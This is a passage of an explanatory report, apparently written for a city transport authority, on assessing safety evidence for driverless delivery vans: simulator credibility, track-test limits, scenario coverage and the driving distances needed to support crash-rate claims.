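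People leave out failures for ordinary reasons as well as dishonest ones. In *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black explain that people often don't report minor failures when a backup system prevents harm, because reporting takes time and the system seems safe. Suppose an emergency brake prevented 40 collisions during a trial of the vans and the operator reported only "no collisions". The authority might conclude that the driving software no longer needed the emergency brake. Koopman and his colleagues see aspects of this problem in the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

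If a company measures progress by how rarely its safety drivers intervene, its staff have a reason to record fewer interventions than occurred. The authority should therefore ask for records of every run that started, with a reason for each one the testers excluded.

### Does following a process make a system safe?

Most of these questions are about how people produced a result, and much of a typical safety file consists of process records such as certificates and training records. The objection is that a company can follow every required step and still build a dangerous vehicle. Koopman, Kane and Black give this some support, writing that AUTOSAR, a common framework for car software, and model-based design have "essentially no predictive power with respect to system safety". They also warn that meeting the US federal vehicle standards is not enough for a safety case that must cover software,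 because those standards focus on mechanical and electrical matters.

Lee and colleagues give an example of an argument from compliance, which runs roughly as follows: the system follows our safety framework, and no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk. An auditor can check the first premise, but the second is a large claim about the world, and a certificate provides no evidence for it.

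Hawkins and Kelly answer this objection well by separating the argument about risk from the argument about confidence. In their framework, an item's trustworthiness depends on the rigour of the process that produced it. A calibration certificate for the speed sensor is a reason to believe the stopping distances in the report, though it does not show that a van stops in time. The objection therefore holds when a company offers process records as direct proof of safety, but not when it uses them to support a particular measurement.

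It also helps to check whether the process ever finds anything. If two years of review minutes record no defects, it is more likely that the reviewers weren't looking carefully than that the software was flawless.

### A good braking report for the wrong software

The operator's file contains a report on braking from 50 km/h. In March, an independent test house ran a van towards a dummy on wet asphalt 120 times. The limit was 25 metres from the point where the dummy became visible, and the longest stop took 23.4 metres. The answers to the screening questions are good except for the first:

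| Question | What the authority finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The test van ran version 4.1; the fleet will run 4.3 | Fail |
| Source | The test house's fee did not depend on the outcome | Pass |
| Record | Full logs, with hashes lodged on the day | Pass |
| Criteria | The plan set the 25-metre limit two weeks earlier | Pass |
| Test data | No images from this track in the training data | Pass |
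| Tools | Calibrated speed sensor; scoring script checked against video | Pass |
| Failed runs | Three runs aborted when the dummy jammed, all listed with logs | Pass |

The difference between 4.1 and 4.3 could matter even if the operator considers it small because only the pedestrian detector changed. Koopman, Kane and Black reject arguments based on how much of the code has changed, since one bad line of code can cause a catastrophic failure. In the longest stop, the van travelled 7 metres before the brakes began to act and 16.4 metres afterwards. At 50 km/h it covers almost 14 metres a second, so if the new detector were only 0.2 seconds slower, the van would need about 26.2 metres to stop and would fail.

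The authority should keep the report as evidence about version 4.1 but not count it towards the claim, which concerns the current configuration. The 16.4-metre result may still be useful if the operator can show that nothing affecting the brakes has changed. Otherwise, the test house can simply repeat the runs with version 4.3 under the same plan. It should also put the dummy in a few new positions, in case the developers have used the March results to tune the new detector.

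## Qualifying results from simulation and test tracks

The operator has to stage dangerous events, such as a person stepping in front of a van, rather than wait for them to happen. It can do this on a closed track with a dummy or in a simulator. The track is closer to reality but slow. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a manufacturer would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that its vehicles kill no more people than human drivers do. Supporting the vans' injury claim would still take about 6 million kilometres. A simulator can repeat one dangerous moment thousands of times, in different weather and at different walking speeds, without hurting anyone.

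A simulated pass is evidence only if the simulator would have shown a failure wherever the real van would have failed. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of simulator error. *False confidence* arises when the simulator misses failures that the real vehicle would have. *False alarms* are failures that occur only in simulation, and engineers waste time investigating them. The authority should worry more about false confidence.

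*Credibility* is justified trust in a model or test environment. Like qualification, it holds only for a stated use. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated vehicle with a real one during violent turns. The largest angle between the direction the vehicle pointed and the direction it moved was similar, at about 85° in simulation and 87.6° in reality. But the real vehicle reached only 5.6 metres per second, against 12.8 in the simulator. These results would support using the simulator to predict how far the vehicle swings round, but not how hard it would hit a wall.

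The stunt tests also show why it is hard to check a simulator in dangerous conditions, where people need it most. A failed stunt can roll a real vehicle over, so the researchers used the simulator to choose conditions in which real tests would be safe. They could therefore compare simulated and real results only in those conditions.

### How far simulated and real results differ

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports some of the most detailed recent measurements, made with a small robot car and a virtual copy of it. The tests used matching indoor courses in four setups: entirely in simulation; with the real car receiving simulated sensor data; with the real car and its real sensor data, plus virtual objects ("mixed reality"); and entirely in reality.

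The tests compared two driving systems. The "end-to-end" system is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. The "modular" system has separate software for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and following it. On an easy course, both systems passed every run in every mode. The table gives the number of failed runs on a harder course, with obstacles on and just after a bend, and in a room that the end-to-end system had not seen in training.

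| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

On the harder course, the same simulator gave false confidence about one system and false alarms about the other. An operator that replaces its driving software therefore can't assume its simulator is still credible.

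These numbers are small. If four failures were spread at random across the modular system's 16 simulated and real runs, all four would occur on the real car about 4% of the time. But the researchers also found that the failures had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean. When they gave the planning software the exact positions of the obstacles, the modular system passed all eight simulated runs and all eight real ones, and the difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

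The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Its braking distance was 12.2% too short, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small, although its right turns were much more accurate. The researchers suspect that the simulator's calibration relied on right turns. These percentages don't apply to a delivery van, which needs its own comparison.

*VP-AutoTest* (2025) reports better agreement for a test platform that combines virtual and physical elements. In five driving situations, including roundabouts and left turns across traffic, its results correlated strongly with real-world data. But correlation can miss a constant error. If a simulator overstated every stopping gap by half a metre, its results would correlate perfectly with reality, yet a van could pass its tests and still hit someone. *VP-AutoTest* also uses an error measure that penalises large differences, and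 the authority should ask for something similar.

Many studies examine the gap between simulation and reality, but often more narrowly than the authority needs. More realistic camera images, for example, do not establish that a simulated van stops when the real one does. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues analysed 235 studies, of which 132 compared simulation with reality directly or in matched cases. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor data and driving behaviour together.

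### A credibility assessment, step by step

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers automated driving systems, sets out a full procedure for qualifying simulation results. A manufacturer that relies on simulation has to write a "simulation handbook" with evidence for each step. A March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, added rules for automated parking and left this procedure unchanged. UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a human driver, has an annex on the same subject. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) offers non-binding guidance on the EU regulation, including an appendix on credibility.

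The procedure covers the whole *toolchain*, meaning all the simulation tools the manufacturer uses together. For the vans, that includes models of the street, sensors, pedestrian, tyres and brakes.

The manufacturer first has to define what the simulation is for, what it assumes, where it stops being valid and how closely it must match reality. The vans' simulator might cover adults who step out in front of a van travelling at up to 50 km/h on dry or wet streets, but not children, whom a parked car hides for longer. The manufacturer also rates how critical each tool is, based on how severe the possible harm is and how much the tool influences the result. FDA's model-risk rating uses nearly the same two factors. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a June UN proposal that would require manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and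 limitations.

The manufacturer also has to justify its confidence in the competence of both the team that validates the simulator and the team that uses it, since the second team can misuse a good simulator by running it outside its limits. The authority is forbidden to "substitute its judgment" on the teams' expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this means the authority can't just adopt the manufacturer's opinion. But lawyers usually write "substitute for", which would mean that the authority can't overrule that opinion. An authority that doubts a team's competence should get legal advice on which reading applies.

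The manufacturer records which input data it used, shows that they cover what the simulator is supposed to reproduce, and explains how it calibrated the model. The robot car's left turns show why coverage matters. A van simulator calibrated with an empty van could have the same problem when the real vans are full of parcels.

*Verification* means checking that the program does its calculations correctly. Engineers look for errors in the code, estimate numerical errors, and vary the inputs to find which matter most. If the simulator updated the scene only every 0.1 seconds, a van at 50 km/h would move 1.4 metres between updates, which is too coarse for judging whether it stopped a metre short of someone. Road grip probably matters a lot. In the March braking report, the van needed 16.4 metres to stop once the brakes began to act, and with 5% less grip it would need about 17.3.

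*Validation* means checking the simulator against the real world. The manufacturer chooses what to compare, such as the moment when braking begins, and sets in advance how closely the results must agree. It may validate separate parts, such as the sensor model, or the whole toolchain. The regulation accepts "one or more" of these, so a manufacturer could apparently validate only the parts. For a claim about whether a van stops, the authority should require validation of the whole toolchain, because slight overestimates of sensor and brake performance add up.

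The manufacturer then estimates the uncertainty in the inputs and in the model's parameters and structure, and runs it through the toolchain to see how much the results could vary. Better measurements would reduce the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, for example about how a wet coat reflects laser light, but more research can't remove natural variation, such as in how fast people walk. The manufacturer has to add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty, but the regulation gives no formula for them.

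Version control applies throughout the procedure. The manufacturer keeps every version of the toolchain that produced data for approval and records which version produced each result. If the simulation contains random elements, the manufacturer must be able to replay a run exactly. Otherwise, an authority that questioned one pass among thousands might be unable to reproduce it.

Two older standards organise similar work differently. NASA-STD-7009, the US space agency's standard for models and simulations, scores several factors separately, so that a strong score for verification can't hide poor input data. ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for models of medical devices, starts from the decision and its risk, then sets how much validation the model needs. The EU regulation compares the quality achieved with that required, but does not define levels for either. In vehicle regulation, credibility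 levels and safety margins were among the points still needing agreement after a workshop on virtual testing in May, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches, including the EU's, and criticises them as "largely declarative" because they rely on what suppliers report about their own models. It adds that they were designed for single models and do not explain how to judge a simulator assembled from many. The second criticism is slightly unfair to the EU regulation, which does mention validating the integrated system. The first is fair, because the regulation allows the authority to run physical tests of the complete toolchain but does not require it to. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, says authorities may similarly require demonstrations,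 audits or more tests under the UN's draft global regulation. An authority that never uses these powers relies mostly on what the manufacturer reports.

### How much margin a simulated pass needs

Suppose the simulator shows a van stopping 1.2 metres short of a pedestrian. Whether this counts as a pass depends on how wrong the simulator tends to be. To measure this error, the operator performs 30 braking runs on the track and repeats each one in the simulator with the same software, speed, surface and dummy position. It then compares the distance between the stopped van and the dummy in each pair of runs. The simulator overstates this distance by 0.4 metres on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 metres.

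Subtracting 0.4 metres from every simulated gap would not be enough, because about half of the errors are larger than that. The authority needs a margin that covers nearly all of them, and it has to allow for the fact that 30 runs give only rough estimates of the average and the spread. Statisticians have a *tolerance factor* for this purpose. For 30 pairs, it is 2.22 if the margin is to cover at least 95% of errors on the dangerous side, with 95% confidence:

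Margin = 0.4 + (2.22 × 0.6) ≈ 1.73 metres

Simulated gaps below about 1.7 metres therefore cannot count as passes. The run that ended 1.2 metres short is neither a pass nor a failure. The operator can repeat it on the track, or simulate it again with the van approaching more slowly. The tightest stop in the March report left 1.6 metres, but it was a pass for version 4.1 because the test house measured it on a real van rather than in this simulator.

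More pairs would reduce the margin. With the same average and spread, ten pairs would give a factor of 2.91 and a margin of about 2.1 metres, while 100 pairs would give a factor of 1.93 and a margin of just under 1.6 metres. If the authority wanted to cover 99% of errors, 30 pairs would give a factor of 3.06 and a margin of about 2.2 metres. The higher coverage may be worth asking for when the operator submits thousands of simulated runs, because a margin that covers 95% of errors could still be too small for many of them.

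The calculation assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the 30 runs are independent and typical of the conditions in which the operator will use the simulator. The normal distribution is the assumption most likely to fail. If the real detector occasionally stopped detecting the dummy for half a second and the simulated one never did, most errors would be small but a few would be around 7 metres, and 30 runs could easily include none of these large errors.

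The operator could avoid the assumption by using the largest observed error as its margin. It would need 59 pairs to cover 95% of errors with 95% confidence; 30 pairs would give only 79%. In either case, the margin applies only to the conditions tested, so thirty runs on wet asphalt do not establish a margin for cobblestones.

### Which tests the authority must see

The EU regulation does not allow approval to rest on computer simulation alone. The manufacturer may combine simulation with track and road tests, but the approval authority must itself conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, leaving out any that fall outside the vehicle's ODD. The city's transport authority is not an EU approval authority, but it could borrow the list. These are the tests most relevant to the vans:

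| Test | Place | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | Track | At least five minutes, with a vehicle ahead that swerves |
| Changing lane, if the van can do so | Track | A faster vehicle approaching from behind |
| Junctions and roundabouts | Road | Different rights of way, with and without traffic lights |
| Traffic rules | Road | Speed limits, crossings, roadworks, officers directing traffic |
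| Avoiding collisions | Track | A pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist at 15 km/h, fallen objects |
| Harmless objects | Track | No braking harder than 5 m/s² for a small branch |
| Following a vehicle | Track | The vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more |
| Another vehicle cutting in | Track | Cases where the van can avoid a crash and cases where it can't |
| Obstacle behind a vehicle that swerves away | Track | A stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian |
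| Parking | Road | Slopes, and spaces of different sizes |

Other tests cover parking facilities, motorways and vehicles that people can also drive manually.

Only the list's tests for parking facilities, where vehicles move slowly, explicitly include a pedestrian who is hidden at first and then crosses. The vans have to handle the same situation at up to 50 km/h. The authority can ask for additional scenarios within the ODD, and it should ask for this one.

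The draft 2026 UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass criteria, according to Japan's representative in a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also summarises an explanation of the draft, proposed by the European Commission in April, that would let assessors use simulation to confirm a manufacturer's claims if they stayed within the toolchain's scope. This would make the credibility assessment more important, because a faulty simulator could mislead the assessor as well as the manufacturer. The main UN regulation, number 185, is not yet binding. The United Nations received the draft on 28 July, and countries have six months to object, according to its notice (2026).

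### What a track test can miss

Test tracks need a credibility assessment too. UN News reports that the new UN rules set credibility criteria for test environments, including virtual ones. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) lists the track equipment that needs validation: vehicles, targets, objects that block the view, and instruments that measure position.

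The most obvious difference between a test track and a street is that the track uses dummies in place of people. Testers use soft targets so that a collision doesn't wreck the van, and the EU regulation requires these targets to match real road users in the characteristics that matter to sensors. A pedestrian dummy therefore has to look like a person and reflect radar and laser light as a person does. Even a good dummy moves on a set path at a set speed, so it doesn't hesitate, look up from a phone or turn back as a pedestrian might.

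Sprinklers let testers produce the same artificial rain every time, but *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that this control is not enough without a comparison with real-world data. Artificial drops might be larger than those in drizzle and affect a laser sensor differently, even if the same amount of water reaches the ground.

The test van may differ from the vans that will deliver parcels. Testers may have to load a special map because the track isn't a public street, and they may add measuring equipment. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to document such changes and ensure that they don't affect the result. It allows testing at any permitted load, provided that the manufacturer's documents show that the system works at every permitted load. The authority should ask for braking runs with the van both empty and full.

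Track tests are also slow to repeat, and the EU list sets no minimum number of repetitions. If a van passes five identical, independent runs, its true chance of failure could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. After the 120 runs in the March report, that upper limit is about 2.5%. Testers also need a rule for mixed results. A May 2026 proposal to amend UN Regulation 171, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would add a paragraph on outcomes that do not repeat. If a van stops four times and hits the dummy once, the authority should require an explanation for the hit and not let the operator replace it with a sixth run.

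The dummy's faults can also carry over into the simulator. The 30 paired runs only compare the simulator with the track, so if the van's sensors detect the dummy more easily than a person in a dark coat, both will make the van look safer than it is, and the 1.7-metre margin won't cover the difference. The operator can check this without endangering anyone by having a safety driver take the van through the city and recording how far away the software first detects ordinary pedestrians. It can then compare those distances with the ones for the dummy. The pedestrians, streets and weather included need to be representative.

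## Checking that tests represent the conditions of use

Suppose the operator submits 1,000 test results, all from the right software and with complete records. In 950 of the tests, one adult crosses a straight, dry road in front of the van. Even if the results are accurate, the authority can learn little from them about how a van handles a wet roundabout with cyclists on it. The authority therefore has to compare the tests with the streets where the vans will work.

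Reviewers should check both the coverage and the representativeness of the tests. *Coverage* is the extent to which the tests include every kind of situation in the operational design domain (ODD). *Representativeness* is how closely the tested situations match those met in use, in both kind and frequency. A set of tests can be good in one respect and poor in the other.

### Which claims need coverage and which need realistic proportions

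Evidence for the crash-rate claim has to reflect how often the vans meet each kind of situation. The narrower claim about an adult who steps out from between parked vehicles has to hold throughout the ODD, so its tests have to cover the range of conditions there, including weather that occurs twice a year.

Tests that match the proportions of real use can leave serious gaps. If one encounter in 2,000 involves a wheelchair user, a random set of 1,000 realistic tests has about a 61% chance of including none. Testers therefore include rare and dangerous situations more often than the vans would normally meet them, but this distorts the average. Suppose a van passes too close to someone in 1% of tests in rain and 0.1% of tests on dry roads. If half the tests are in rain, the overall rate is 0.55%, but if only 15% of real encounters happen in rain, the rate in use would be about 0.24%.

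The operator can correct for this if it knows the real proportions, which engineers call *exposure*. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how to estimate risk by multiplying the exposure of each kind of scenario by the chance of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then adding up the results. Weighting can't account for situations that nobody tested.

Exposure figures also have to be fairly precise. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 26262 grades exposure in steps that differ by a factor of ten. That may be precise enough for ranking hazards, but an error of that size could change an estimated crash rate from one per 2 million km to one per 200,000 km.

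### Breaking the ODD into combinations

To measure coverage, engineers divide the ODD into attributes and list the possible values of each. For the vans, the list might look like this:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Dry, drizzle, steady rain, heavy rain | 4 |
| Light | Bright sun, overcast, low sun | 3 |
| Road | One-way street, two-way street, junction, roundabout, pedestrian crossing | 5 |
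| Other road user | Adult on foot, child on foot, wheelchair user, cyclist, car, bus or lorry | 6 |
| Van's speed | Up to 10, 11–25, 26–40, 41–50 km/h | 4 |

This gives 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 1,440 combinations. A few rarely occur, such as bright sun in heavy rain, and the operator can leave them out if it records why. Each remaining combination still needs details before anyone can test it, such as where the cyclist comes from and how fast. Ten variations of each would take 14,400 runs, which is reasonable for a simulator but not for a test track.

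*Pairwise testing* needs far fewer runs. It requires every pair of values, such as "roundabout" and "cyclist", to occur together in at least one test. The vans need at least 30 tests, because the five road types and six kinds of road user form 30 pairs and each test can include only one of those pairs.

Pairwise testing can miss failures that require three or more conditions at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a NASA application in which a single value triggered 67% of the failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. Some failures in other systems required combinations of four to six values. Kuhn and his colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more, and consider it insufficient for mission-critical software.

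For example, the vans might fail to detect a cyclist only when the sun is low and drizzle covers the camera. There are 72 combinations of road user, light and weather, so 30 tests would leave at least 42 untested. Testing every combination of three values would take at least 120 runs.

The NASA figures come from ordinary software, in which a bug often appears every time the right conditions occur. A learned detector might miss the cyclist only once in 50 attempts, so passing each combination once would be weak evidence even if the operator tested all 1,440. Pairwise testing is best treated as a minimum for track tests. The operator can run the full list in the simulator, within its limits, and should use the hazard analysis to identify combinations that need many repetitions.

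Some newer simulators make the counting harder. *WM-Cov* (2026) is about simulators built on a *world model*, a neural network that has learned to generate traffic scenes, and notes that most work on coverage assumes more conventional simulators. If the operator requests a cyclist in drizzle from such a model, the cyclist might fade out of the scene before the van arrives. The operator should therefore count what happened in each run instead of what it requested.

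### Estimating how much nobody has seen

The list of attributes cannot include a situation nobody thought of, but there is a method for estimating how often the vans will meet one. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

Suppose the operator has driven the vans around the city with safety drivers and recorded 20,000 encounters, meaning occasions when a van had to brake firmly or steer around someone. Staff sort these into types, and 60 of the encounters are of a type that occurs only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is:

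60 ÷ 20,000 = 0.3%

To see why this works, imagine that each of the 20,000 encounters in turn had arrived last. Its type would have been new only if no other encounter shared it, which is true for 60 of them. Simple frequencies would give unseen types a probability of zero, which is too low.

If the fleet has 400 such encounters a day, it will meet about one new type a day at first. The rate should fall as the records grow. If another 30 types had occurred exactly twice, the estimate's 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 0.4%.

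A new type may be harmless, such as a man carrying a mattress, whom the van avoids like any other pedestrian. The estimate also gives only the total probability of all unseen types, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* makes clear, so the authority can't use it to find out how likely any particular one is. And it assumes that the 20,000 encounters are a random sample of what the vans will meet. If the operator recorded only on weekdays, the result would not apply to the Saturday market, however many weekdays the operator added. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) raises the same problem for coverage, which may stay incomplete even with unlimited data if people collect the data in the wrong way.

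The answer also depends on how finely staff divide the types. If they merged "cyclist towing a trailer" and similar rare types into "cyclist", the 60 single sightings might fall to six and the estimate to 0.03%, although nothing on the streets had changed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 states and raised the share of the data in rarely seen states. With an even finer division, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. The paper presents its method as an application of Good–Turing, but these results were calculated from simple frequencies, which leave out unseen states.

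### Comparing a set of tests with real operation

The authority can also measure how far the proportions in the tests differ from those in use, commonly with the *total variation distance*. To calculate it, the authority finds the difference between each category's share of the tests and its share of real operation, ignoring the sign, then adds up the differences and halves the total. The result is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if no category appears in both. If 50% of the tests but only 15% of real encounters are in rain, and the categories are rain and no rain, the distance is (0.35 + 0.35) ÷ 2 = 0.35.

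Nobody knows the exact proportions of different conditions in real use. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) start with an informed guess, which might come from weather records or traffic surveys, and update it with observations. They also vary how much weight the guess gets, so the result is a range.

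Suppose the operator guesses that 15% of encounters happen in rain, but 30 of the first 100 do. If the guess counts as much as 20 observations, the new estimate is (20 × 0.15 + 30) ÷ 120 = 27.5%. If it counts as much as five, the estimate is 29.3%. After 10,000 observations, the guess would hardly affect the estimate.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrated the method on 1,600 artificial scenarios. They used five attributes with two values each, such as day or night and light or heavy traffic, which gives 32 categories. They allowed for links between attributes, such as higher speeds on motorways than in towns. They also oversampled difficult scenarios, giving bad weather 1.4 times its normal weight. The distance between the scenarios and estimated operation ranged from 0.0011 to 0.0045, and they concluded that the scenarios were highly representative.

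That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The published weights imply a distance of about 0.11 between the scenarios and the everyday proportions used as the initial guess, more than 20 times the largest reported value. The example probably used the scenarios' own counts as the observations of real operation. If so, the method largely compared the scenarios with themselves, and a close match was inevitable. Doubling the weight of the initial guess also roughly doubles the reported distance, which fits this explanation. The paper acknowledges that both sets of data often come from the same source and leaves the problem for future work.

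The method is still useful if the operator measures real operation separately. But the range reflects only the weight given to the guess. In the rain example, it runs from 27.5% to 29.3%, whereas the sampling error with 100 observations is about nine percentage points either way. The authority should ask for a range that includes this error.

### Does coverage only measure the choice of categories?

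There is good evidence that a coverage score mostly reflects how someone drew up the list of categories. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, sorted recordings of German motorway traffic into ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in. About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one category. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would have raised this to 100%. Using just two categories, "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway", would also have given 100%, but would be useless for finding gaps.

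The coverage score depends as much on the rule for counting as on the list of attributes. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues describes a measure that considers each attribute separately. By that measure, the vans could score 100% with six tests, but covering every pair takes at least 30 tests and covering every combination takes 1,440. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) weights attributes by their importance to collision risk, which is sensible but adds another choice that affects the score.

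The objection shows that "100% coverage" can't be interpreted without the list and the counting rule. A low score is still useful because it shows that situations somebody considered important haven't been tested. Situations missing from the list are a harder problem. The vans' table, for example, doesn't include electric scooters.

Experts can review the list for omissions, preferably experts who did not write it. A cycling group or the fire service might notice an omission that engineers would miss. Shared databases can also help, because they contain scenarios from accident records and everyday driving that one operator would never collect alone. Op den Camp and de Gelder name Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and Scenario.center as examples. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, such collections have developed in isolation and lack common standards. ERTICO, a European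 transport partnership, lists an EU project called SYNERGIES as running until May 2027. The project aims to provide access to the collections through a single system and to add urban and rural scenarios. The urban ones would be useful to a delivery operator, since much of the research described here uses motorway data.

Software can also find the categories. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, trained a neural network to group three-second recordings of motorway traffic. They then calculated how many recordings they would need for 95% confidence of having seen every category, including a hypothetical unknown one that makes up 1 in 1,000 recordings. They would need 3,853 recordings with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. Their data set had about 14,000, so by this test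 it was complete with 64 categories but not with 128 or 253.

Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way yet to choose the number of categories. They also balanced the data to make staying in lane, moving left and moving right about equally common, so the category frequencies are not those of a real motorway. Software can find patterns that experts overlooked, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide them, and the software can't find anything missing from the recordings, such as a scooter.

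For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. None reported an established method for deciding when test scenarios were realistic enough or covered enough situations. Some relied partly on engineering experience, and time and money also limited how much they tested. The sample is small, and the researchers found seven of the nine through existing contacts, but it would be surprising if a good method existed and none of them had mentioned it.

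The last reply is to restrict the ODD to conditions the operator has tested. Song and colleagues include this among the possible outcomes of a review. Where it works, it is the strongest of the three replies, because it removes the gap without anyone having to prove that the vans could handle the untested conditions. If the operator has hardly tested roundabouts, the authority can require routes that avoid them. If the gap is heavy rain, the vans can stay in the depot or stop somewhere safe when it starts, as long as they can reliably detect it.

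But the authority can only exclude conditions that the operator can predict or the vans can recognise in time. It can't keep scooters, children or wheelchair users off the streets, and the operator couldn't follow a rule that the vans may run only when none are nearby. The operator therefore has to run the missing tests for them. It should also test how the vans respond to things that fit no category, for instance by putting unfamiliar objects on the track and checking that the vans slow down.

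## Judging records of real operation

In ordinary traffic, the vans meet situations as often as they really occur, without anyone selecting them. These include the electric scooters that the operator left off its list. Operating records are therefore the most direct evidence about a crash rate. But injury crashes are rare, so measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving, and a record can make a fleet look safer than it is even when every entry is true.

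### How far the vans would have to drive

The validation target of about 6 million km without an injury crash follows from the 95% confidence that the authority requires. To derive it, imagine vans that are exactly at the limit of one injury crash per 2 million km and work out how likely they are to get lucky. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counts of rare events. Over a distance in which such vans would have *m* crashes on average, their chance of having none is e^−m. The distance is long enough once that chance falls to 5%:

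e^−m = 0.05, so m = 3.00

Distance = 3.00 × 2 million km = 6.0 million km

One crash does not show that the vans are unsafe, but the operator then needs more driving as evidence that they are safe. If m crashes are expected, the chance of having at most one is e^−m × (1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is 4.74. For at most two crashes, the term in brackets becomes (1 + m + m²/2), and the chance falls to 5% when m is 6.30.

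| Injury crashes | Multiplier | Distance needed | Time at 7,500 km a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 6.0 million km | 800 days |
| One | 4.74 | 9.5 million km | About 1,270 days |
| Two | 6.30 | 12.6 million km | 1,680 days |

The authority and the operator have to choose a row before the driving starts. If the operator instead plans for 6.0 million km, extends to 9.5 million after one crash and then to 12.6 million after a second, vans exactly at the limit get three attempts. Their chance of passing at some point is then about 9% instead of 5%.

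Vans that meet the permitted rate can also fail this test. If their true rate were one injury crash per 4 million km, half the permitted rate, they would have only a 22% chance of driving 6.0 million km without one. Even at one per 20 million km, the chance would be 74%.

The fleet needs the authority's approval before it can drive for 800 days on the city's streets, so operating records alone cannot justify the launch. A trial with five vans and safety drivers would take about 22 years to do the same driving. The calculation also assumes that nothing relevant changes during the driving, and no operator will leave its software unchanged for that long. Bayesian methods can give earlier records partial weight after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies one such method to a change of season.

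A shorter record can still support a weaker claim. If a pilot program covered 1.2 million km without an injury crash, dividing 3.00 by that distance gives an upper limit of 2.5 injury crashes per million km, which is five times the rate the authority will accept.

### The distance needed for deaths

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this kind of calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3.00 by that rate gives 275 million miles (about 440 million km), which a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. No company had driven nearly that far at the time, and people often cited the figure as proof that road testing could never show whether driverless cars were as safe as human drivers.

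Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, put the American rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate lowers the required distance to 250 million miles. Waymo had passed that distance by the end of June 2026, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver.

But 250 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. One death would raise the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two to 525 million. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries in its published results, and says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths alone. The national rate is also a poor match because it includes motorways and country roads, and because it counts people killed, while studies of driverless fleets usually count vehicles involved in crashes.

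Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of miles with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it depends on the simulator's credibility, and the crashes all come from a single suburb.

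### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

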